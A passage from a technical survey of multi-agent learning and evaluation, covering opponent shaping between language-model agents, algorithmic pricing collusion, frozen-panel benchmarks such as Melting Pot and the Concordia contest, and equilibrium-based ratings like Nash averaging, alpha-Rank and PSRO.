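LOLA earns more than a naive learner whichever update rule the other side uses. The naive learner also does better against LOLA than against another naive learner, so being steered isn't necessarily bad for it. The researchers then tried a more elaborate agent that assumed its counterpart was using LOLA. Against a LOLA agent it earned −1.17, less than plain LOLA's −1.04, so there was no sign of an arms race in this game.

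LOLA needs a lot of information about the counterpart. In its basic form, the agent can read the counterpart's parameters. In a harder game, where two agents collect coins and hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, LOLA agents with this access picked up their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to infer the parameters from behaviour, they did so only about 60% of the time. The agent must also guess how fast its counterpart learns, and *COLA* (2022) points out that this guess may be wrong. When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *LOQA* (2024) describes several attempts to fix LOLA, including one that makes the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent and another that blends LOLA with a more stable rule.

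### Shaping a language model through its weights

LOLA uses second derivatives, which are hard to compute for a language model, and the rival's parameters, which are usually secret. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) avoids both problems with ShapeLLM, a method in which the shaper learns from experience which moves lead its counterpart to learn something useful.

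Both agents began as copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. They were trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which updated only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, and a component that predicts future rewards. Each agent chose its move by producing a single letter, such as C or D, and received a penalty for any other output.

The agents played trials of five episodes, with 20 rounds in each episode and five copies of the game running in parallel. One agent was a naive learner, whose prompt contained only the rules and the moves from the previous round. It learned through its weights, updating its adapters after every episode to raise its episode score.

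The shaper's weights changed only at the end of the trial, in an update meant to raise its total reward over all five episodes. Its prompt also contained a running count of every outcome since the trial began, for example one round of mutual cooperation and three of mutual defection. It had no access to the naive learner's weights, but it could detect changes in that agent's behaviour from the counts. A move that lowered the shaper's reward in the first episode could raise it by the fifth, and the total would include both effects.

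In three of the games, the shaper could exploit its counterpart. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Matching pennies pays 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. In chicken, two drivers get 2 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, both get −5.

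The other two tested whether shaping could help both sides. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each and two who both hunt hare get 1 each, while a player who hunts stag alone gets 0 and leaves the other with 3. The last game was the prisoner's dilemma again, except that the shaper got 6 for mutual cooperation. As a baseline, the researchers trained pairs of naive learners on the same games. After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds, with these average payoffs per round:

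| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner ended up cooperating almost all the time with the shaper, which almost always defected. The naive learner's payoff fell far short of Powers and Shoham's safety requirement, which is 1 per round in this game. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the naive learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly towards zero.

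This isn't an equilibrium, and a naive learner that tried defecting often enough would have had a strong reason to keep doing it. The result in chicken looks more durable. Against a driver who always goes straight, swerving yields 1 and going straight yields −5, so the driver who swerves has no reason to change with further learning.

In the stag hunt, 90% of the naive pairs settled on hare, while every run with a shaper settled on stag. The two versions of the prisoner's dilemma are the most revealing comparison, because the bonus appears only in the shaper's rules. The naive learner faces the same game with the same starting model and update rule, yet it earns 0.10 against one shaper, 1.00 against another naive learner and 2.86 against a shaper whose rules favor cooperation.

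Part of the shaper's advantage might come from having more information. To check, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of outcomes in the current episode. This made almost no difference in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. But that count restarted each episode, whereas the shaper's ran through the whole trial. The control therefore doesn't separate the effect of a longer memory from that of training on the total for the trial.

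### Choosing strategies during a conversation

Language-model agents can also adapt without changes to the model's weights. *ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Sotopia, a benchmark in which two agents play characters with private goals, such as a homeowner and an unwelcome guest. The agents talk for up to 20 turns, and another language model scores the conversation on seven scales, including progress towards the goal and the effect on the relationship.

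ALSO gives an agent 12 written strategies. One tells it to open with a small concession, for example, and another tells it to mirror the other party's last move. Before each turn, the agent adds one of these to its character description. A small neural network predicts from the conversation so far how much reward, v̂ₖ, each strategy k would earn. The method keeps a running score for each strategy,

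Sₖ ← 0.9 × Sₖ + v̂ₖ

and chooses strategy k with probability proportional to exp(ηSₖ), where η sets how strongly it favours high scores. Old predictions fade, so the agent can respond when its counterpart changes, and the random choice makes it harder to exploit. After the turn, a language model rates the result and the small network trains on the rating. The design borrows from Exp3, but Li and colleagues do not claim a regret guarantee for it.

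In the main experiment, both agents ran their own copies of ALSO and learned only from their own rewards. On the 14 hardest scenarios, the overall score was 3.53, compared with 3.02 for agents with no added strategies. On all 90 scenarios, it was 3.89, compared with 3.62. The relationship score, which ranges from −5 to 5, rose most, from 1.32 to 2.43 on the hard scenarios.

The best competing method, INSTINCT, also chose strategies during the conversation, though Li and colleagues classify it as a method that assumes stable rewards. It scored 3.43 on the hard scenarios and 3.85 overall. Most of the improvement over plain agents therefore came from choosing strategies, and the design for changing counterparts added 0.10 and 0.04 to these scores.

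These scores come from pairs in which both agents adapted, so an ALSO agent may have done well partly because its counterpart also used ALSO and had become easier to deal with. Overall scores were lower when only one side adapted than when both did, on each of the two language models tested. That fits this explanation, but two adapting agents would also do better if each improved on its own.

The researchers also found that the reward for a given strategy drifted over a conversation, with variances between 0.004 and 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute this to co-adaptation, but an opening concession would probably earn a different rating on turn 2 than on turn 18 even if the other agent never adapted. Measuring the drift again with one side's strategy fixed would help separate the effects of co-adaptation and timing.

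### What moves the endpoint

A co-learning experiment can show where a given pair of update rules leads from a given starting point. It can also show which side steers the other if the experimenter changes only one side's update rule. The exact final payoffs are much harder to generalize to other settings.

The results depend on learning rates and other settings. In matching pennies, Garcia Segura and colleagues found that two naive learners with the usual settings settled on predictable moves instead of the equilibrium. The pair stayed near the equilibrium after the researchers cut the learning rate by a factor of ten and reduced one other setting, so the baseline of about zero in the table depends on those changes. They also adjusted the shaper's settings for each game, and in some cases for each counterpart, because outcomes under the default settings varied widely between runs. The experiments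 show that a well-tuned shaper can steer this learner, but a shaper that had to use one configuration against unfamiliar agents might do worse.

How the agents start out playing can matter just as much. In the control experiment on chicken, the naive learner with extra information earned 2.60 and its counterpart earned 1.38. When the researchers changed the letters for the counterpart's two moves from S and G to N and M, the better-informed learner earned 1.00 and the other earned 3.00, although the game's payoffs and the update rules were unchanged. The language model had different initial leanings towards the new letters, so the agents started out playing differently. The first result is therefore not clear evidence that the extra information helped.

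The shapers coped better with such changes. Against naive learners that began by cooperating roughly 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, they earned between 3.95 and 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma. A prompt that set out the payoffs as a table lowered this to 3.50. Listing the moves in reverse order caused more trouble, because both agents then began by choosing the first move listed almost every time. In some runs of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken they never tried anything else, so the researchers had to add a reward for exploration.

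Stopping a run early can also mislead. In the pricing experiment, profits started well above the competitive level because random prices are on average higher than competitive ones. A short run would therefore have shown a high Collusion Index before the firms had learned to collude. To account for this, Calvano and colleagues compared profits with what the firms would have earned by charging the competitive price whenever they weren't exploring. The firms beat this benchmark quite early, but only by a little at first.

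Sessions with identical settings can end differently. In the pricing experiment's most closely studied setting, 28% of sessions ended with both firms charging the same constant price, and 37% ended with constant but unequal prices. Prices repeated every two periods in another 24% and followed longer cycles in the remaining 12%. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, objects that studies of this kind usually report only average prices and profits, which hide such differences. A tester who freezes one of these firms and uses it as a counterpart is testing against only one of these outcomes, and a firm from another session could behave rather differently.

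### Whether deployment leaves enough time

The main objection to the pricing results, made by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel in *Artificial Collusion* (2026), is that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's aims. If a firm changes its price once an hour, 850,000 periods take 97 years. They take eight years at one change every five minutes and about ten days at one per second. The objection is therefore convincing for most shops. It is weaker for financial markets, where prices change far more often, though Calvano and colleagues accept that such markets would need a different model of supply and demand.

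Firms could shorten the wait by training their algorithms in simulation, where a session takes a few seconds of computing time. But the algorithms learn to coordinate with a particular rival, and most of that coordination disappears when they face a new one. Profits start to rise long before the algorithms settle, so some collusion could appear sooner than the convergence times suggest.

Den Boer and his co-authors also object that the competitors in these experiments run the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, which in practice might itself require an agreement between them. Calvano and colleagues did test firms with unequal costs, and the index was still 76% when one firm's costs were half the other's. They nevertheless listed competition between different kinds of algorithm as an open problem. (Firms might not choose Q-learning in the first place, since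 *Artificial Collusion* reports that the first alternative pricing rule outperforms it.)

For language models that learn through their weights, the number of rounds is less of an obstacle. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained for 200 to 300 epochs. If an epoch is one trial, that is 100,000 to 150,000 rounds, which a service handling 10,000 negotiations a day, with 20 messages each, would exceed in a day. Weight updates are scarcer than rounds. On the same assumption, the naive learner updated its weights at least 1,000 times, at five updates per trial. That many updates would take 83 years at one a month and almost three years at one a day. A monthly retraining run would probably change a model much more than one of these small updates, so the real time could be far shorter.

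The shaper also supplied all of the naive learner's training data, which no single buyer could do for a seller's agent with thousands of customers. Foerster and colleagues mention a comparable case, in which the operator of a fleet of cars uses their pooled data to train new policies and send them out from time to time. Each car's driving would have little effect on the next policy, but a competitor's entire fleet might affect it considerably.

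A shaper might practise in advance on a copy of an open model. But Garcia Segura and colleagues tested each shaper only against the learner it had trained with, so it isn't clear how much of its skill would carry over to other learners.

The objection hardly applies to ALSO, where conversations last at most 20 turns and most of the rise in average rewards comes within the first five. Real negotiations can easily last that long. But ALSO's agents choose strategies based on the rewards they expect to earn themselves, and the method doesn't reward them for changing what their counterparts learn. The clearest evidence of steering still comes from the experiments with long training.

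## Benchmarks with a frozen set of counterparts

When an agent and its counterparts are both learning, a tester can't easily tell whether a higher score means the agent got better or its counterparts got easier to deal with. The most common remedy is to store a panel of counterpart snapshots and run every candidate agent against it, without letting the panel learn from the tests. This keeps the reference population D fixed. If a revised agent π′ scores higher than the old agent π, the difference S(π′, D) − S(π, D) comes from the revision or from chance.

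### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning. The benchmark has 21 small simulated worlds, called substrates, and about 85 tests. In the Clean Up substrate, for example, players earn rewards by harvesting berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river.

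The agents under test are the "focal population" and the other players are the "background population". A test scenario combines a substrate with a background population. Developers can train their agents on a substrate for as long as they like, but the agents never encounter the background players before the test.

The researchers trained the background players, or bots, by rewarding them for particular events, and sometimes combined several learned behaviours with a few lines of code. One bot in Clean Up cleans the river only if other players are cleaning it. Its policy is frozen, but it still reacts to what the focal agents do during an episode.

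For a scenario with m focal players, the score is

R̄ = (1/m) Σ E[Rᵢ], summed over the focal players i,

where Rᵢ is player i's total reward in an episode. The expectation covers the random draw of focal players from one population and bots from the other. The bots' own rewards don't count.

In "visitor" scenarios, the bots outnumber the focal players. Many of these scenarios test whether a newcomer can pick up the local conventions. In "resident" scenarios, the focal players are the majority, so most of an agent's counterparts come from its own population. A developer who changes the agent also changes most of its counterparts, even though the bots stay frozen. All of an agent's counterparts stay frozen only in visitor scenarios with a single focal player.

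Rewards differ greatly between scenarios, so Leibo and colleagues rescaled them to give the worst agent 0 and the best agent 1. The worst was often an agent that moved at random. The best was often an "exploiter", which had trained directly on the test scenario for up to a billion steps. The scores therefore depend on which agents the researchers included. A stronger exploiter would lower the other agents' scores even if they played the same way.

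The tests revealed weaknesses that did not show in training scores. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own rewards and others, called prosocial, on the group's shared reward. In versions of the stag hunt and another coordination game, two of the prosocial methods did about as well as their selfish versions in training but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. The prosocial agents had practised only with other cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial methods learned policies that clearly beat random play.

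*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the same protocol. Leibo and colleagues had expected later background populations to include agents trained with newer methods. These agents would keep the tests challenging, but researchers would have to rerun old agents to compare their scores with new ones.

### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that applied this protocol to language-model agents. The contest used Concordia, in which agents state their intended actions in ordinary language and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. It had five settings: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants playing games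 such as the prisoner's dilemma.

All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Contestants supplied only the scaffold around it, so no team could win by paying for a better model. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Teams had two months to develop their agents on public scenarios and could get an automatic score at most once a day. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios, which changed the time, place and number of players and introduced unfamiliar background characters.

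The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario. Unlike Melting Pot's scale, this one doesn't depend on who else entered. Results varied widely between scenarios, with average scores close to 0.9 in one. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills they thought it required. The labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in an average agent's expected score. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. These estimates are rough, because eight labels spread over five settings overlap a good deal, and a setting might be hard for some other reason.

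Several contestants said that their agents scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been overfitted to the public scenarios. But the final evaluation changed both the settings and the characters, so it can't show how much of the drop came from unfamiliar counterparts. Contestants also complained that the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which disrupted their earlier baselines. A cleaner test would have put new characters into the old scenarios and kept the model the same.

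Some teams designed agents around the structure of the test. Sherlock looked for copies of itself and changed strategy depending on whether it found any. Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself so that it could cooperate with them. In resident scenarios, where copies are the majority, this could raise an agent's score without making it any better with strangers. It didn't help much here, as Sherlock came 23rd and Secret AIgent 20th out of 26, counting the baseline.

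After the main evaluation, the five leading agents and the baseline played against one another. The organisers ranked them by Elo, a rating system from chess in which agents gain more for beating highly rated opponents. The agent MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to counter each opponent, had come first in the main evaluation with 1588 points. Against the other finalists it came last with 1433, behind even the baseline. The agent taehun_cgcal rose from fourth to first.

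MegaMind and taehun_cgcal were nearly tied in the first ranking. MegaMind led by 24 points, which on the usual Elo scale means that it should win 53% of comparisons between them. It later trailed by 128 points, which lowers that figure to 32%. Elo is noisy, though, and three voting-based methods ranked MegaMind fourth among the finalists instead of last. All three still ranked taehun_cgcal first. The best agent against the organisers' characters was therefore not the best against agents that other teams had built to win.

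### Testing an edit while rivals make their own

A frozen panel can also help an agent that is learning in a market with other learners. If a seller's agent edits its instructions and earns less the next week, the edit may have been bad, or the agent's rivals may have improved. Zhang, Xia and colleagues address this problem in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (August 2026) with OASE, a method that freezes a temporary panel each time the agents decide on their edits.

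Their experiments had four agents, each with a "skill library" of up to five written rules. A language model played each agent, and the same model, with different prompts, proposed edits to the rules and summarised past rounds as a memory. The model's weights never changed. A run lasted 15 generations, each with 20 rounds of ordinary play, after which every agent could revise its library.

One of the two test games was a first-price auction. Each bidder privately learns what the item is worth to it, a value v between 0 and 1. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. With four bidders, everyone bidding 0.75v is an equilibrium. The agents began with a rule to bid 0.9v, which wins more often but earns little.

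OASE archives all four libraries from every generation, but not the agents' memories, so it gives old rivals a standard neutral memory. When an agent considers an edit, OASE draws its rivals from the eight most recent snapshots with equal probability. Meta-game methods can weight past rivals by an equilibrium instead. The archive stays fixed until all four agents have decided, and then the accepted edits take effect together.

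The model proposes four revised libraries for each agent. For each candidate, OASE draws 64 pairs of a snapshot and a random seed. The seed fixes the bidders' values and how ties are broken. For each pair, the agent plays the same auction twice, once with the candidate and once with the current library, with its value, rivals and memory unchanged.

For example, suppose the agent's value v is 0.8 and the highest rival bid is 0.55. The current rule bids 0.72 and earns 0.08, while a candidate that bids 0.75v pays 0.60 and earns 0.20, which puts it ahead by 0.12. If the highest rival bid is 0.65 in the next draw, the current rule still earns 0.08, but the candidate loses and earns nothing, so it is behind by 0.08.

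Writing Xₖ for the candidate's payoff in draw k, Yₖ for the current library's payoff and m for the number of draws, the estimated improvement is

Δ̂ = (1/m) Σ (Xₖ − Yₖ)

and its variance is

Var(Δ̂) = [Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)] / m.

If the two libraries played separate auctions, their payoffs would be independent and the covariance would be zero. When they share a draw, a high value or a set of weak rivals tends to help both, so the covariance is positive and the variance of the difference between their payoffs falls. In the auction, Zhang and colleagues measured a variance of 0.00056 with pairing and 0.00111 without it. Without pairing, a tester would need about twice as many auctions for the same precision.

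Pairing probably helps less in long conversations. In an auction, the seed fixes everything except the bids, but in a fifty-message negotiation, the two runs may grow less and less alike after the first message that differs.

The last step is an acceptance gate, which Zhang and colleagues describe in two ways. In their overview, a candidate passes only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its improvement is above a margin δ. The simpler version, used in the experiments with a fixed δ of 0.005, requires only that Δ̂ be at least δ. If several candidates pass, OASE chooses among them with a ranking that favours larger improvements and, to a lesser extent, rules that differ from the other agents' rules. If none passes, the agent keeps its current library.

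The choice of gate makes a large difference. A variance of 0.00056 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.024, nearly five times the margin. If the comparisons at the gate were this noisy, a candidate with no real advantage would still pass about 42% of the time. A 95% confidence bound would have required an estimated improvement of about 0.044. The fixed margin also does not correct for choosing the best of four candidates, which favours the one that was luckiest in its 64 draws.

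In practice, each agent accepted an edit only about once in five generations. Most proposals must therefore have been worse than the current rules or made no difference to the bids. Zhang and colleagues compared OASE with a baseline modelled on Reflexion, an earlier method in which an agent revises its own instructions after feedback. The baseline adopted its edits without testing them first. These are the averages over 20 runs:

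| | OASE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Auction: edits accepted per generation, all four agents | 0.78 | 3.98 |
| Auction: final distance from equilibrium | 0.057 | 0.133 |
| Auction: average gain still available to a best response | 0.0101 | 0.0486 |
| Cournot: edits accepted per generation, all four agents | 0.73 | 4.00 |
| Cournot: final distance from equilibrium | 0.065 | 0.077 |

At the equilibrium, a bidder with value v wins with probability v³ and earns v/4 when it wins, for an average profit of 0.05 per auction. An agent that adjusted its bidding to exploit the baseline agents could therefore gain almost as much as a bidder's equilibrium profit. Against the OASE agents, it could gain about a fifth of that. Zhang and colleagues found these responses with a limited search, so a true best response might gain more.

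In the Cournot game, four firms choose how much to produce, the price falls as total output rises, and each firm knows only its own costs. Both methods moved closer to the equilibrium. OASE's distance from it fell from 0.109 to 0.065, only a little better than the baseline's 0.077.

The auction result is less impressive than it looks, because OASE mostly stopped its agents from drifting from where they started, and agents that never accepted any edits would not have drifted either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to run OASE without its gate to know whether the gate caused the improvement. OASE also had much more evidence than the baseline. Testing four candidates on 64 paired draws requires up to 512 simulated auctions per agent in each generation, whereas the baseline learned only from the 20 ordinary rounds. The results support testing edits before adopting them,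 but showing that the archive helps would require comparing OASE with a version that used only the latest rivals.

### Benchmarks made of successive versions

Other benchmarks freeze a sequence of versions instead of a single panel. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses chains of related tasks in which file paths, software dependencies, codebases or a user's preferences change from one step to the next. The agents tested averaged 39.6% accuracy. On the chains of command-line tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of individual versions but only 31.8% of complete chains, most of which have five versions. If its failures had been independent, it would have completed only about 10% of the chains, so the failures must have been concentrated in particular chains. In the software chains, the researchers apply a reference solution after each step, whatever the agent wrote, so every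 agent faces the same sequence and an early mistake can't carry over into later steps.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three successive versions of 123 tool servers, which are programs that give a model access to services such as train timetables. A language model changed the servers between versions, for example by adding a tool or rewriting a tool's description, following patterns that the researchers had found in real servers. Another model graded the agents' work from 1 to 10. Between the first and last versions, GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 7.22 to 6.18, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. The three models would have scored about equally in a test on the original servers alone.

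Some of this drop may come from the tasks, which Liu and colleagues wrote for the original servers. GPT-5.4 also scored 12.3% lower on real older versions of some servers than on the current ones. Lower scores on both older and newer versions would make sense if the tasks suited one version best.

The changing parts in both benchmarks are mostly software and tools. EvoArena's users come closest to being counterparts, but their conversations are recorded in advance, so they can't respond to the agent. A fixed sequence of changes is a reasonable model of a tool that its developer would have updated regardless of what the agent did, but it can't show how a rival would react to losing.

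### Repeatability and relevance

A frozen panel is most useful when a developer wants to know whether an edit made last week helped. Anyone can repeat the test, pairing the runs reduces how many are needed, and few real counterparts will have changed in a week. The panel becomes less useful as the real counterparts change, especially once they include versions missing from the panel.

Frozen counterparts also make overfitting easier. A frozen seller will fall for the same trick every time, even after repeated losses that would eventually lead a real seller to change its behavior. Melting Pot's exploiters trained on this kind of weakness. Hiding the panel helps, but each published score reveals a little about it. Contestants in the Concordia contest made 878 submission attempts, and many watched the public leaderboard and adjusted their agents to match what seemed to work.

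In their June 2026 position paper, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue for testbeds in which the counterparts update their policies in response to the agent under test. They call an evaluation static if its test distribution doesn't depend on that agent. They argue that adding more tasks or more varied counterparts won't fix a static evaluation, because it still leaves out the agent's effect on everyone else.

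Their mathematical argument splits the effect of an improvement in two. If θ stands for the agent's parameters and πⱼ for the policy of another agent j, then

dJ/dθ = (∂J/∂θ with the others fixed) + Σⱼ (∂J/∂πⱼ) × (dπⱼ/dθ).

A frozen panel measures how a change to the agent affects its score when its counterparts stay the same. It doesn't measure how the counterparts react to the change or how their reactions affect the score. If the agent learns to exploit a habit of its counterparts, its test score rises, but the counterparts now have a reason to drop the habit. If they react strongly enough, the agent's deployed score falls even though its test score rose. For example, an agent that bargains harder may score better against a frozen panel of sellers but worse in deployment, because sellers respond by switching to a tougher version of their own agent.

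This conclusion holds only if the others' reactions hurt the agent, which isn't always true. In the stag hunt experiments, the naive learner adapted to the shaper and both ended up better off. A test against frozen hare hunters would have understated the shaper's performance. A frozen panel can therefore overstate or understate an agent's performance, and the size of the error depends on how much the counterparts learn from that particular agent.

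However, adaptive panels make it hard to compare scores over time. If an agent scores 0.70 in March and its successor scores 0.72 in September, after the panel has spent six months learning, the successor could be much better or no better at all. Scores are also hard to compare between two candidates tested on the same day, since each will have changed its counterparts by the end of the test. Trivedi and colleagues require scores to be comparable across runs, systems and populations of counterparts, and they say that no existing approach meets all their requirements.

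One compromise is to fix the counterparts' update rule but let their policies change. Every candidate starts against the same snapshots, which follow that rule for the same number of rounds. The candidates will end up with different counterparts, but those differences are part of what the test is meant to measure. The tester needs many runs because outcomes can vary even when the setup is identical; pricing algorithms with identical settings have settled on quite different outcomes. The results apply only to the chosen update rule, and real counterparts may learn differently.

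Testers can also link an old panel to a new one by running the old agent against the new panel. Suppose the March agent scored 0.70 against the March panel, and its successor scored 0.72 against the September panel. If the March agent scores only 0.58 against the September panel, then its successor is better by 0.14 against current counterparts, and the change of panel lowered the March agent's score by 0.12. This works only if the tester can still run the March agent exactly as it was, including its underlying model.

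## Meta-games: scoring strategies against a population of alternatives

A tester who runs a frozen panel has to decide how much weight to give each counterpart. Equal weights count a seller's agent that loses money on every deal as heavily as one that a sensible operator might use. A meta-game is another way to set the weights. Its moves are whole strategies, such as "install this pretrained pricing agent and let it keep learning slowly", and its payoffs come from playing those strategies against each other. The analyst finds the mix of strategies that would last if everyone picked the most profitable option, then scores each strategy against that mix.

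### From simulations to an equilibrium

The standard method is empirical game-theoretic analysis. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, date its earliest published example to 2001, when William Walsh simulated bidding strategies in a supply-chain auction for his doctoral dissertation, estimated their payoffs and looked for equilibria among them. Researchers later used the method to study the Trading Agent Competition, in which teams entered agents in simulated markets. It helped explain why the 2003 tournament was prone to ruinous price cutting.

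In the simplest case, two players choose from the same list of K strategies. The analyst simulates every pairing many times and enters the average payoffs in a K-by-K matrix, where M(i, j) is what strategy i earns against strategy j. The matrix is itself a small game, and the analyst searches it for a Nash equilibrium, usually one in which both players draw from the same mixture σ, which gives each strategy a weight. The equilibrium regret of strategy i is then

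regret(i) = M(σ, σ) − M(i, σ).

Here M(i, σ) is strategy i's average payoff against opponents drawn from the mixture σ, and M(σ, σ) is the mixture's average payoff against itself. Any strategy with a positive weight in σ has zero regret, since players would otherwise drop it. Any other strategy's regret is what an operator would lose per game by using it in a market at equilibrium. The mixture serves as the reference population, with weights derived from the payoffs rather than from the tester's judgement or a count of the strategies in use.

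Wellman and colleagues stress that the matrix is only a model of the real game. The simulator is an approximation, the payoffs contain sampling noise, and the list of strategies normally covers a small part of what players could do. Analysts therefore tend to iterate, using each equilibrium to decide which strategies to add and which pairings to simulate next.

### Duplicates and newcomers

Leaderboards mostly use win rates or Elo ratings. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, pointed out that a single number per agent can't describe cyclic results, such as those they found among Go programs. AlphaGo's value-network version beat its policy-network version 70% of the time, the policy-network version always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the value-network version 60% of the time. Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

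Ratings also depend on which other strategies are in the pool. If rock-paper-scissors is scored +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, each strategy's average payoff is 0 against a pool containing one copy of each, itself included. Adding a second copy of scissors raises rock's average to (0 − 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = +1/4 and lowers paper's to (1 + 0 − 1 − 1)/4 = −1/4, although rock and paper play as before.

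Nash averaging, the remedy that Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, scores each agent by its average payoff against an equilibrium mixture. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. With two copies of scissors, that mixture is 1/3 rock, 1/3 paper and 1/6 for each copy. Rock then scores −1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 0, and so does everything else. (In a game like this one, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the mixture earns 0 against itself, so the Nash average is just the regret with a minus sign.)

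If someone then releases a strategy that beats all the others, the equilibrium puts all its weight on that strategy, and the score of every older strategy drops from 0 to −1.

| | Plain average, two scissors | Nash average, two scissors | Plain average, newcomer added | Nash average, newcomer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | +1/4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Paper | −1/4 | 0 | −2/5 | −1 |
| Scissors (each copy) | 0 | 0 | −1/5 | −1 |
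| Newcomer | – | – | +4/5 | 0 |

Equilibrium scores therefore go out of date just as plain averages do. If the newcomer beat each rival by an average of only 0.01, it would still take all the equilibrium weight, though the others' scores would fall only to −0.01.

A tiny change in the results can move a score a long way. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, which uses the log-odds of winning as payoffs, agent A beats agent B about 82% of the time, B beats C equally often, and A and C are almost even. If C has a tiny edge over A, the equilibrium is split between A and C, and B scores 0 because it loses to A and beats C by the same margin. If A has the tiny edge instead, all the weight goes to A and B's score falls to −1.5. An update that barely changed A could therefore sharply lower B's score.

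Whether a rating should ignore duplicates depends on why they are in the pool. If the second scissors is there because someone uploaded the same agent twice, ignoring it is clearly right. But if half of the opponents an operator will meet play scissors, rock will earn +1/4 per game on average, and the plain average is the better forecast. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that requiring a rating to ignore duplicate tasks is highly constraining and can have counter-intuitive effects. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that the protection against duplicates may also disappear when analysts extend equilibrium ratings to games with more players, or to games in which both sides can gain.

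Balduzzi and colleagues also applied Nash averaging to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, treating the games as opponents. Human players tied with the best agents under this method, but ranked below them when all games were weighted equally, as is usual. They think equal weighting favoured the AI agents because the collection contained too few games that test specifically human skills. They warn that the method's results are only as good as the data, and that users can't choose the weights themselves, though they may have good reasons to prefer different ones.

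### Rankings based on imitation

Equilibria are hard to compute in general, a game may have several, and learners often cycle without settling on one. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) therefore ranks strategies by how long a population of imitators would spend on each.

The model starts with m individuals who all play the same strategy. Very rarely, one of them switches to another strategy at random. Pairs of individuals then compare payoffs, and each is more likely to copy the other if the other earns more, until the new strategy has either taken over or died out. If it earns Δ more than the old strategy, it takes over with probability

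ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−αmΔ)),

or 1/m if Δ is zero. The parameter α sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a strategy that beats the current one (+1 against −1, so Δ = 2) takes over 18% of the time. An equally good strategy takes over 2% of the time, and one that loses to the current strategy almost never does. If this process continues for long enough, the population spends a stable share of its time on each strategy, and those shares are the scores.

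In rock-paper-scissors, the population moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, spending a third of its time on each. But duplicating a strategy changes the α-Rank scores. With a second copy of scissors and the same settings, rock gets 40%, paper 20% and each copy of scissors 20%. A population of paper players now has two strategies that can displace it, so it lasts half as long as a population of rock players.

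Unlike a Nash average, these shares describe a process that might keep cycling, so they may be a better guide to a market that never settles. But they apply only if strategies spread by imitation, and a new strategy that beats all the others would still account for nearly all of the time.

### Training the newcomers

An analyst doesn't have to wait for someone else to release a better strategy. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, an algorithm that trains new strategies as it goes. It starts with one policy for each player, usually one that moves at random, and then repeats these steps:

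1. Simulate the policies against each other and fill in the payoff matrix.
2. Compute a mixture of policies for each player, for example an equilibrium.
3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the others' mixtures.
4. Add the new policies to the list.

The opponents' policies and mixtures stay fixed during a round of training, so the learner doesn't face non-stationarity.

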